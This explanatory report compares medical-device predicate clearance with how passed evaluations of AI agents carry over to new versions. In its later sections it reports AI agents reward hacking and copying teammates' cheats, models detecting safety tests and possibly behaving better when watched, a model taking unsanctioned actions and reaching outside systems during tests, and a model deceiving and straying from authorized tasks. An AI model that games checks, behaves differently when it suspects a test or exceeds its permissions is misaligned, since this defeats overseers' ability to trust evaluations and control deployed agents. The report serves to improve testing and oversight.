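The developer might replace the agent before such an experiment ended. Few companies would repeat a six-month study for every version, so the developer would probably argue that the new agent is similar enough to the old one for the results to still apply. US medical device law has allowed such arguments since 1976. They are reasonable when the parts that matter have stayed the same. But after many small changes, a product can differ greatly from the last version that anybody tested thoroughly.

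### How the FDA compares a device with its predicate

A maker that uses the 510(k) route proposes a predicate, and FDA reviewers decide whether the comparison holds. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, describes the steps:

1. The reviewers check that both devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the comparison fails.
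2. They check whether the devices have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If so, the new device is substantially equivalent.
3. If the characteristics differ significantly, they ask whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If so, the comparison fails.
4. Otherwise, they examine the maker's test methods and data to decide whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

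Suppose a company makes a battery-powered version of an infusion pump that used to need a wall socket. The intended use is the same, and reviewers still need to know whether the pump delivers the right dose without interruption. They can probably find out from bench tests of the battery. If the new pump also chose the dose, reviewers would have to ask whether it chooses well, which they never had to ask about the old pump.

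A device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found that it broke certain rules on labeling or quality. A voluntary recall does not disqualify it, and companies start nearly all recalls themselves, so the rule excludes very few devices.

### How small losses add up

Comparisons need some tolerance, because the same product rarely gets the same score twice. Suppose a regulator clears an agent that completes 95% of its test tasks, and then clears any new version that scores no more than one point below the version before it. The next version passes with 94%, and the one after that passes with 93%, because the regulator compares it only with the 94% version. If each version keeps losing a point, the eighth new version scores 87%. It fails 13 tasks in 100 instead of the original 5, even though every version passed and nobody cheated.

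A fixed standard prevents small declines from accumulating across versions. If every version must score at least 94%, the first successor still passes, but the second fails at 93%. Comparing every version with the original has the same effect.

Comparing each new version with the one originally approved, rather than only with the previous version, also makes a gradual decline easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 94%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 6,400 tasks for each version. Detecting a fall from 95% to 87%, which could build up over several updates, takes only about 160.

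A chain of comparisons permits a decline but does not cause one, and real products often improve from one version to the next. A fixed standard can permit a decline too. If the first agent scored 99% and the standard is 90%, later versions can lose nine points and still pass. Someone also has to raise the standard as products improve, or it goes out of date. According to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*, the FDA went ahead with a pathway that relies on published criteria for sutures and other familiar devices, despite resistance from industry.

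### The hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known example of a chain that went wrong is DePuy's ASR hip, the metal-on-metal implant that did so much damage but received only a Class II recall. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy Orthopaedics claimed the hip was equivalent to two earlier metal-on-metal products and a set of adapter sleeves because they were similar in design, materials and intended use. The FDA cleared the hip that August. In 2008 DePuy applied to sell larger sizes under the name ASR XL. DePuy wrote in the application, which Innolitics reproduces, "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes." The FDA cleared the larger sizes too, without clinical data.

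Hip implants of this type were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. But Congress had temporarily let Class III device types from before 1976 use the 510(k) route, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval for them. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for the remaining decisions. At the end of 2012, 19 types were still using the exception, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013).

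Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. According to their account, quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the chain ended at three metal hips sold before 1976. All three had left the market long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. The ASR XL also combined three features that earlier hips had only separately, which Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". Nobody had tested that combination in patients.

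Each increase in size could look harmless even if the total increase in risk was large. RAPS describes a study in *The Lancet* that found failures of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2% with each extra millimeter of head size. DePuy's ASR heads ranged from 39 to 55 millimeters in 2005, and the 2008 application extended the range to 63. If the pattern held over that range, a two-millimeter step would raise the failure rate by only about 4%, but the largest head would fail about 60% more often than the smallest (1.02²⁴ ≈ 1.6).

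The timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first warnings from abroad to 2007, when Australia's joint registry reported that ASR patients had high rates of revision, meaning surgery to replace or repair the implant. The FDA cleared the larger sizes the following year. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

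Britain's fixed standard for hip implants was that no more than 10% should need revision within ten years, or roughly 1% a year. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* gives the ASR's rate as 7.5% after three years, more than twice the benchmark. This was clearly bad even without a comparison to other metal hips. But the benchmark could not have kept the ASR off the market at the start, because a new hip has no revision data yet.

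Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian registry showed a difference between the ASR and conventional hips after nine months. That seems plausible. If 7.5% of ASR patients and 3% of other patients need revision within three years, a three-year trial with 400 patients in each group would probably detect the difference. A nine-month trial would need many more patients, because fewer hips would have failed by then.

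The ASR gets attention because it failed, so it can't show how often long chains of inherited approval cause harm. Surgical mesh does show how many later approvals can trace back to one early product. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, including one from before 1976 with 183. The FDA's website had no clinical data for any of the 11. The agency may have seen more than it published, but surgeons and patients could not check whether it had.

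### Whether recalled predicates produce recalled devices

If faults pass down a chain, devices with recalled predicates should have more recalls themselves. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

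Differences between types of device could produce a result like this even if devices inherit no risk from their predicates. Suppose there are 1,000 infusion pumps, 10% of which have a Class I recall, and 9,000 wheelchairs, 0.5% of which do. Each has a predicate of the same type, and a predicate's recall has no effect on its descendant. On average, 100 pumps and 45 wheelchairs will have recalled predicates, and about 7% of these 145 devices will have recalls themselves. About 1.4% of the other 9,855 devices, mostly wheelchairs, will have recalls. Devices with recalled predicates appear about five times as risky because most of them are pumps.

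Recall rates differ widely between types of device. Only 0.3% of the cleared devices in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* had a Class I recall, and Dubin and colleagues found that the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for cleared ones. Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this problem, but matching accounts only for the characteristics used to match. Two pumps may look alike in a database although one delivers nutrition and the other a heart drug. A new device and its predicate also often come from the same company, so poor manufacturing could cause both recalls without any fault in the design.

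If the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 37% of these Class I recalls (0.441 × (1 − 1/6.4)). If device types and companies explained all of it, the predicates would account for none. The true share is probably in between, since some devices clearly inherit faults from earlier designs.

The study of 35,176 clearances mentioned earlier is Everhart and colleagues' *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023). According to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Schmitt reports that only 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices cited any predicate with a recall. Even a complete ban on such predicates could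 therefore have prevented at most about 6% of the recalls in the study.

That is far below the 44.1% in the other study, probably because Everhart and colleagues counted recalls still in progress, while Kadakia and colleagues counted a predicate's past Class I recalls and included only devices that had themselves had the most serious failures.

Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with newer predicates, which doesn't fit the view that old predicates are to blame. When a predicate has been on the market for fifteen years, its faults have had time to appear, so a maker can avoid copying them. Device type could also explain this result, because fast-changing products such as software have newer predicates and may have more recalls. The researchers called their study exploratory and reported associations, not causes.

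Eric Henry, the regulatory adviser who considers most recalls unremarkable, told Schmitt that a company may have fixed the fault before anyone used its device as a predicate. Or a later change to the predicate may have caused the recall, in which case the new device might never have had the fault. Henry's objections are good reasons for looking at the cause of each recall and for Everhart's proposal that makers should explain why a predicate's problem does not affect their own device. At present, makers don't have to mention an ongoing recall.

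Kadakia and colleagues wanted safeguards against bad predicates, while according to the larger study, as quoted by MedTech Dive, regulators "would need to weigh multiple factors" before changing the rules. The evidence fits the second position better, although explaining a predicate's recall would take a maker very little effort.

### AI devices whose predicates had no AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had first-generation predicates without AI. In some radiology and blood-testing lines, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology.

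For example, a company might get approval for a program that measures lung nodules by citing an earlier program that only displays scans. Another company might then cite the measuring program to get approval for one that predicts which nodules are cancerous. Doctors may have used the display program safely for years, but that is no evidence that the prediction program can recognize cancer.

Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. This was mildly reassuring in 2023, although the devices were new. It is less reassuring now that Lee and colleagues have traced many recalls to diagnostic errors.

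### The FDA's unfinished advice

The FDA's 2023 draft recommends that makers choose a predicate that was cleared using well-established test methods, still performs as expected, has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and has never had a design-related recall. If no such predicate exists, the maker should explain how the new device avoids the known problems. The FDA considered publicizing devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but decided after public comments that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have decades of reassuring data, while old software may lack modern security features.

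The advice would not bind anyone even in final form. BioWorld reported in December 2023 that industry nevertheless regarded it as "extralegal". This is presumably because the law allows predicates that the draft discourages.

The FDA did not make its draft guidance on predicates a priority in 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the draft on the "Under Construction" list, which is for work the agency will do as resources permit and sits below both lists of documents it intended to publish that year. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for this draft means by December 2026. Taylor (2026) described the agency's fiscal 2027 priorities in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, a headline that does not mention predicates.

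### UpDoc and the insulin calculator

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the patient's insulin plan, including the starting and maximum doses and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the app gives the next dose. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on December 23, 85 days after receiving the application, under the number K253281. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator in which patients enter their readings by keypad. Both products come under a regulation for lung-function calculators, which also covers other dose-calculating programs.

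The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc's app lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency did accept software tests, a risk analysis, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. UpDoc also submitted cybersecurity tests. But the application included no study of whether patients who used the app had better blood sugar or fewer dangerous episodes.

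The case for inheriting approval is fairly convincing for the dose calculation. Software tests can check the calculation thoroughly because it follows fixed rules that the clinician chose. But the conversation is new, and if a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the calculator will work out the correct dose for the wrong number. d-Nav's record is little help here, because its patients typed instead of speaking.

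UpDoc has limits that reduce the harm from such errors. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. This limit is relative to the previous dose, so the dose can still drift. Three wrong increases in a row could take a patient from 20 units to almost 35. The clinician's maximum dose stops this drift because it is a fixed standard. The app also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the plan does not cover.

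The FDA's public documents do not name a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that UpDoc's maker was reported in 2024 to be using several, including GPT-4, and that it advertised patient-facing language models when it launched its platform in June 2026. Innolitics could not tell whether the launched product was the cleared one. The government spokesperson said that the FDA has authorized no generative AI device, which adds to the uncertainty. A hospital that wants to buy UpDoc should ask which model it uses, whether the version the FDA reviewed included that model, and who decides when to replace it.

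Some clinical evidence also exists outside the application. Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomized trial at Stanford, published in 2023, of a voice-based AI program that helped patients manage insulin. The trial supports the general idea, but it ended in 2022, so it can't show how well a newer model understands patients.

### Changes authorized in advance

The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc. A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A PCCP lets the maker make the changes listed in the plan without a new 510(k), provided each one passes the plan's tests. If the maker departs from the plan in a way that would normally require a new 510(k), it must file one.

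UpDoc's plan allows changes to default settings, new types of insulin, additional dosing features, a different interface and new ways to enter data. Before each release, the software must pass every automated test, and data imported from another source must exactly match data entered by hand. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. These requirements stay the same from one release to the next.

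Some permitted changes are larger than they sound. The plan lists Spanish and Mandarin support as examples of interface improvements. A translated menu is easy to check, but understanding a spoken blood-sugar reading in another language is a new skill. Passing a few tests proves little about that skill. Even after 300 spoken readings without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident only that the app mishears fewer than about one in 100. The public summaries don't give the number of test cases. They also don't list replacing a language model among the permitted changes.

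A company can write a similar plan before it deploys an agent, when nobody is impatient to release the next version yet. The plan should list the expected changes, the tests for each change and the scores required. The company should also keep the original version's results so that testers can compare every later version with them.

### Which changes should void an agent's earlier pass

When an agent changes, the company should ask which evidence depended on the part that changed. The table applies this question to the wholesaler's invoice agent.

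| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to do before full use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different model | Tests of the payment limits and the list of approved bank accounts | Repeat the full evaluation against the original pass marks, then run a month in shadow |
| Access to the company's email | The results for invoices that arrive the old way, while email is switched off | Write new tests with hostile and misleading emails, then run a supervised trial |
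| A higher payment limit | The measured error rate | Collect enough clean invoices to justify the larger possible loss |
| Invoices in a new language | The results for existing suppliers | Test the new invoices separately, with a clerk releasing the payments |
| Reworded instructions to the model | Tests of the limits and permissions | Repeat the evaluation, and add a shadow run if the results change |
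| A new color scheme for the clerks' screen | Nearly everything | Check that clerks can still see the warnings |

If a company puts a new model in an existing product, the earlier score no longer applies, even if the new model is better on average. The new model may make fewer mistakes with amounts but more with duplicate invoices. A higher total score could hide this, so the company should compare the new agent with the original on each kind of error.

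New tools and permissions are easier to overlook, because the model stays the same and the old evaluation still gives the same score. But the old evaluation contains no emails, so it doesn't test how the agent responds to one from a fraudster. Combining two agents causes the same problem as the ASR's split predicate. One agent may have passed a test of reading suppliers' emails, and another a test of paying approved invoices. If the wholesaler merges them, an email can lead directly to a payment, which could not happen in either test.

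A supplier's silent update is harder to manage because the wholesaler doesn't know that it needs to test anything. The wholesaler should ask for notice of updates in the contract and have the software record the model's version with every payment. As a backup, the agent can process the same 200 old invoices every night in a sandbox. If an update introduces a mistake that affects one invoice in 100, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will show it (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A language model's answers sometimes vary without any update, so a single changed answer is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model was updated.

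If the wholesaler discovers an update late, it also has to recalculate its estimate of the error rate. Suppose it has counted 15,000 invoices without a payment to a wrong account and concluded that the rate of such errors is probably below one in 5,000. It then learns that the supplier replaced the model after the first 6,000. The current model has handled only 9,000 of the invoices, so its error rate could be as high as one in 3,000. With 3,000 invoices a month and a limit of $5,000 per invoice, the wholesaler should now plan for an average loss of up to $5,000 a month instead of $3,000, or lower the limit until the new model has handled another 6,000 invoices without an error.

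## What a passed evaluation shows about an agent

The wholesaler's estimates, such as at most one wrong account in 3,000 invoices, come from a statistical rule that applies to any evaluation an agent passes without a mistake. The rule gives the strongest conclusion that a flawless result can support. It assumes that the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use. Most evaluations don't fully meet these assumptions, so they support weaker conclusions.

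### The rule of three

The insulin program needed about 3,000 clean conversations to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the same calculation works for any number of tests. If an agent fails a proportion *p* of its tasks at random, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean tests, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

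| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, an agent could still fail 3,000 times in a million tasks. It could also never fail, since 3/*n* is only an upper bound on the failure rate.

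Predicting how an agent will perform after a test requires some prior assumption about how reliable such agents are. A tester with no relevant knowledge might treat every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that tester would calculate about a 50% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 tasks, and about a 9% chance of none in the next 10,000. A tester who knows that similar agents have worked well would calculate higher chances, but the extra confidence would come from those agents' records, not from this test.

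Automated runs are cheap, but the wholesaler would have trouble finding 300,000 different invoices to test. At 3,000 a month, it would take more than eight years to receive that many. Software could create variations by changing names and amounts, but a variation may not count as a new test. If the tester writes 20 versions of each of 50 invoices, and the agent treats all versions of an invoice alike, 1,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 50, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 6%.

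An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent mishandles one routine invoice in 10,000 and one unusual invoice in 20. If 1% of the test invoices are unusual, it will mishandle about 6 in 10,000 during testing. If 10% of the real invoices are unusual, it will mishandle about 51 in 10,000 once deployed.

Random testing is even less useful for measuring the risk of fraud, because a fraudster chooses what to send. If one wording in a million gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it repeatedly.

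### Average scores hide inconsistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The paper uses those answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it attempted each question in a group four times.

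The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The table compares some of the models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on four tries at each of four similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
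| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single tries but by 29 points on the strictest measure. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might think the two were nearly interchangeable.

These results also show why repeated tests aren't independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would answer a question correctly on all four tries about 91% of the time (0.978⁴). It actually did so 97.5% of the time, because it got almost every question right on every try and a few wrong on every try. Repeating a test on a model with such consistent errors reveals almost nothing new.

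Close variants were more informative, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. By a standard statistical correction, 1,000 questions in groups of four would give about as much information on the better models as roughly 600 to 800 independent ones. That is much better than the worst case of 20 identical invoices, so a tester who can't collect new tasks should at least vary the old ones.

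Random slips and consistent errors also need different remedies. The wholesaler can catch many random slips by running the agent twice on each invoice and sending a clerk any invoice where the results differ. This won't catch an invoice that the agent misreads the same way every time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure to random slips and about half to consistent errors.

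About three-quarters of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small is harmless when someone is counting mugs, but one wrong digit on a scanned invoice can turn $500 into $900.

Models fail more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual human testers got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistent people are, so the results don't show that a clerk would be more reliable than an agent.

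Agents also have more chances to make mistakes than these models did, since the exam had no tools or multi-step tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 90% of the time. It can finish more tasks correctly than that if it notices and corrects its mistakes, so testers should score the finished task as well as the steps.

### Agents may behave differently together

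Most evaluations test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of automated checks, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty check, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that check.

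In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible checks would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when theirs left it out. A company could therefore invalidate an evaluation the agent had already passed by adding one apparently harmless sentence to the agent's instructions.

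An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but that was not enough to stop the cheating. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. They may have treated the record as a source of methods that work, regardless of the label. A company whose agents share a record should probably remove rejected work from it.

Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of cheats reached 30% within a few rounds. In equally large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents had cheated, so tests of individual agents would have given almost no warning.

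The rule of three doesn't hold here because it assumes that failures are independent, and one agent's failure can cause another's. A thousand agents that each fail once in 1,000 tasks may make scattered mistakes for months and then hundreds in one afternoon.

These numbers may not apply directly to invoices, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so even the ranking of models may depend on the setup. In the networks, no agent cheated when it moved on to a second problem.

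Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent only 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But a warning helped much less once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

### The tested agent may not be the deployed agent

Besides the model, tools and permissions, a pass depends on settings that customers rarely see. One is reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. More effort usually costs more, so a developer may test an agent at the highest setting and run it at a lower one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, lowering the effort cut GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strictest measure from 92% to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 68% to 35%. Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed. The wholesaler should ask which setting produced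 the score it was shown and which setting is used in the service it is paying for.

Safety tests often differ from real use on purpose. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2026 that their agents had reached real outside systems during tests. In the cases examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions. This is standard for tests of hacking ability, because testers want to know what the model can do if the safeguards fail. A good result in such a test is therefore more reassuring than usual, though a bad one may overstate the danger of the released product.

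The mismatch can also make the product riskier than the test, as when a customer connects the agent to accounts that no evaluation included. Testers can't always remove the mismatch, because a realistic test may itself be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest evaluations after an incident in its own testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. Those precautions seem sensible, but restricting internet access makes the tested agent less like the one an attacker would use.

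### Models that recognize tests

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, especially when it has a reason not to. The report concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

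The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility and still act as it would have anyway, as an honest cashier does when a customer might be a store inspector. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. And the figure would mean less if the model had the same suspicion during most of its real work, because the suspicion would then not distinguish tests from real work.

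A good result is harder to interpret when the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 safety tests without a failure and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion has no effect on its behavior, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the agent always behaves well when it is suspicious, only the other 40 runs are informative, and its failure rate when it isn't suspicious could be as high as 7.5%. The test results alone don't show which upper bound applies. Even the 40 runs may be unrepresentative, since something about those tasks kept the agent from suspecting a test.

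Newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognizing tests. Both explanations fit the same test scores but imply very different behavior in use.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

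Evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to detect that it is being tested, matters less for many business agents than for frontier safety. An agent that misreads a blurred invoice will probably misread it whether or not it detects signs of a test. Awareness matters most when the evaluation checks whether the agent would break a rule, because the agent can pass by following the rule only when it detects such signs.

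### Safe because it can't, or because it won't

Anthropic's report, published in August, estimates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Much like a safety case, it builds its conclusion from separate claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe misalignment it hasn't found is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

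METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

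The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it redacted nothing. Their reason for agreeing still matters, because if a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, that safety may disappear when a more capable model replaces it.

Capability limits are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of other evidence from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, models now score so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer distinguish them.

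In November, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

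METR has also relied on evidence from use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that, without weeks of public deployment free of major incidents, METR would have been less confident that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report and said it would probably have disagreed with the company based on that report's evidence alone, but evidence gathered after release changed its view. This is awkward for anyone using evaluations to decide whether to release a model, because some of the most reassuring evidence existed only because the company had already released it.

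Limits on an agent's permissions support the same argument more firmly, because they still hold when a more capable model replaces the current one. A company should prefer them to a finding that the current model isn't capable enough to misuse its access.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that an agent never does something, but no number of passes proves it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's tests, with its usual safeguards against misuse for hacking switched off. That result puts the rate under those conditions somewhere between about 11% and 35%. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, a sample that small could not have ruled out a rate of 7%.

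When a company decides whether to deploy a whole agent, failing an evaluation can also be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 20% of the agents that reach the final evaluation are unsafe, and the evaluation fails 60% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. An agent that fails then has a 75% chance of being unsafe, while one that passes still has about a 10% chance. If unsafe agents learn to recognize the evaluation, so that it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to about 17%.

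In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI didn't need to know how often this would happen to real customers, because deceiving people in tests, possibly even while suspecting a test, is a good reason to hold a model back.

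OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may well have fixed the faults, but passing the tests its predecessor failed is weaker evidence of safety than failing them was of a fault, because developers can keep changing a model until it passes. In the example above, an unsafe agent has a 40% chance of passing one evaluation. If the developer makes three versions with no real improvement, and their results are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.6³). Customers should ask how many versions failed before the one on sale passed, and whether the developer held back some tests for the final version.

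A failed evaluation can be misleading too. When Kelly and colleagues checked 251 groups of questions for problems such as ambiguity and wrong official answers, they had to discard 115. A model could have answered some of those questions correctly and been marked wrong. In Vaid's experiments, honest programs failed the faulty check while programs that cheated passed. A developer should investigate a failure before abandoning an agent, but keep the agent out of use in the meantime, because a delay is usually less damaging than a harmful launch.

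### Whether better tests close the gaps

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that most of these problems are faults in particular evaluations, which testers are already correcting. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, measures the consistency that ordinary scores don't show. Models are improving on it quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the strictest measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, while OpenAI's best score rose from 83% with GPT-6 Astra to 92% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also keep 432 of the 544 questions private, so developers can't simply train on them.

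Tests of agents in groups are easy to add. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. To test the wholesaler's agent in a sandbox, a tester could plant a record showing that another agent paid an invoice without matching it to a delivery and that the payment software accepted the payment. If the wholesaler's agent then skips the match too, the company has found the problem before deploying the agent.

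Developers can also search much larger samples than any evaluation contains. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems, but this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for a Claude model to read. The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in those records, provided the model reading them could recognize one.

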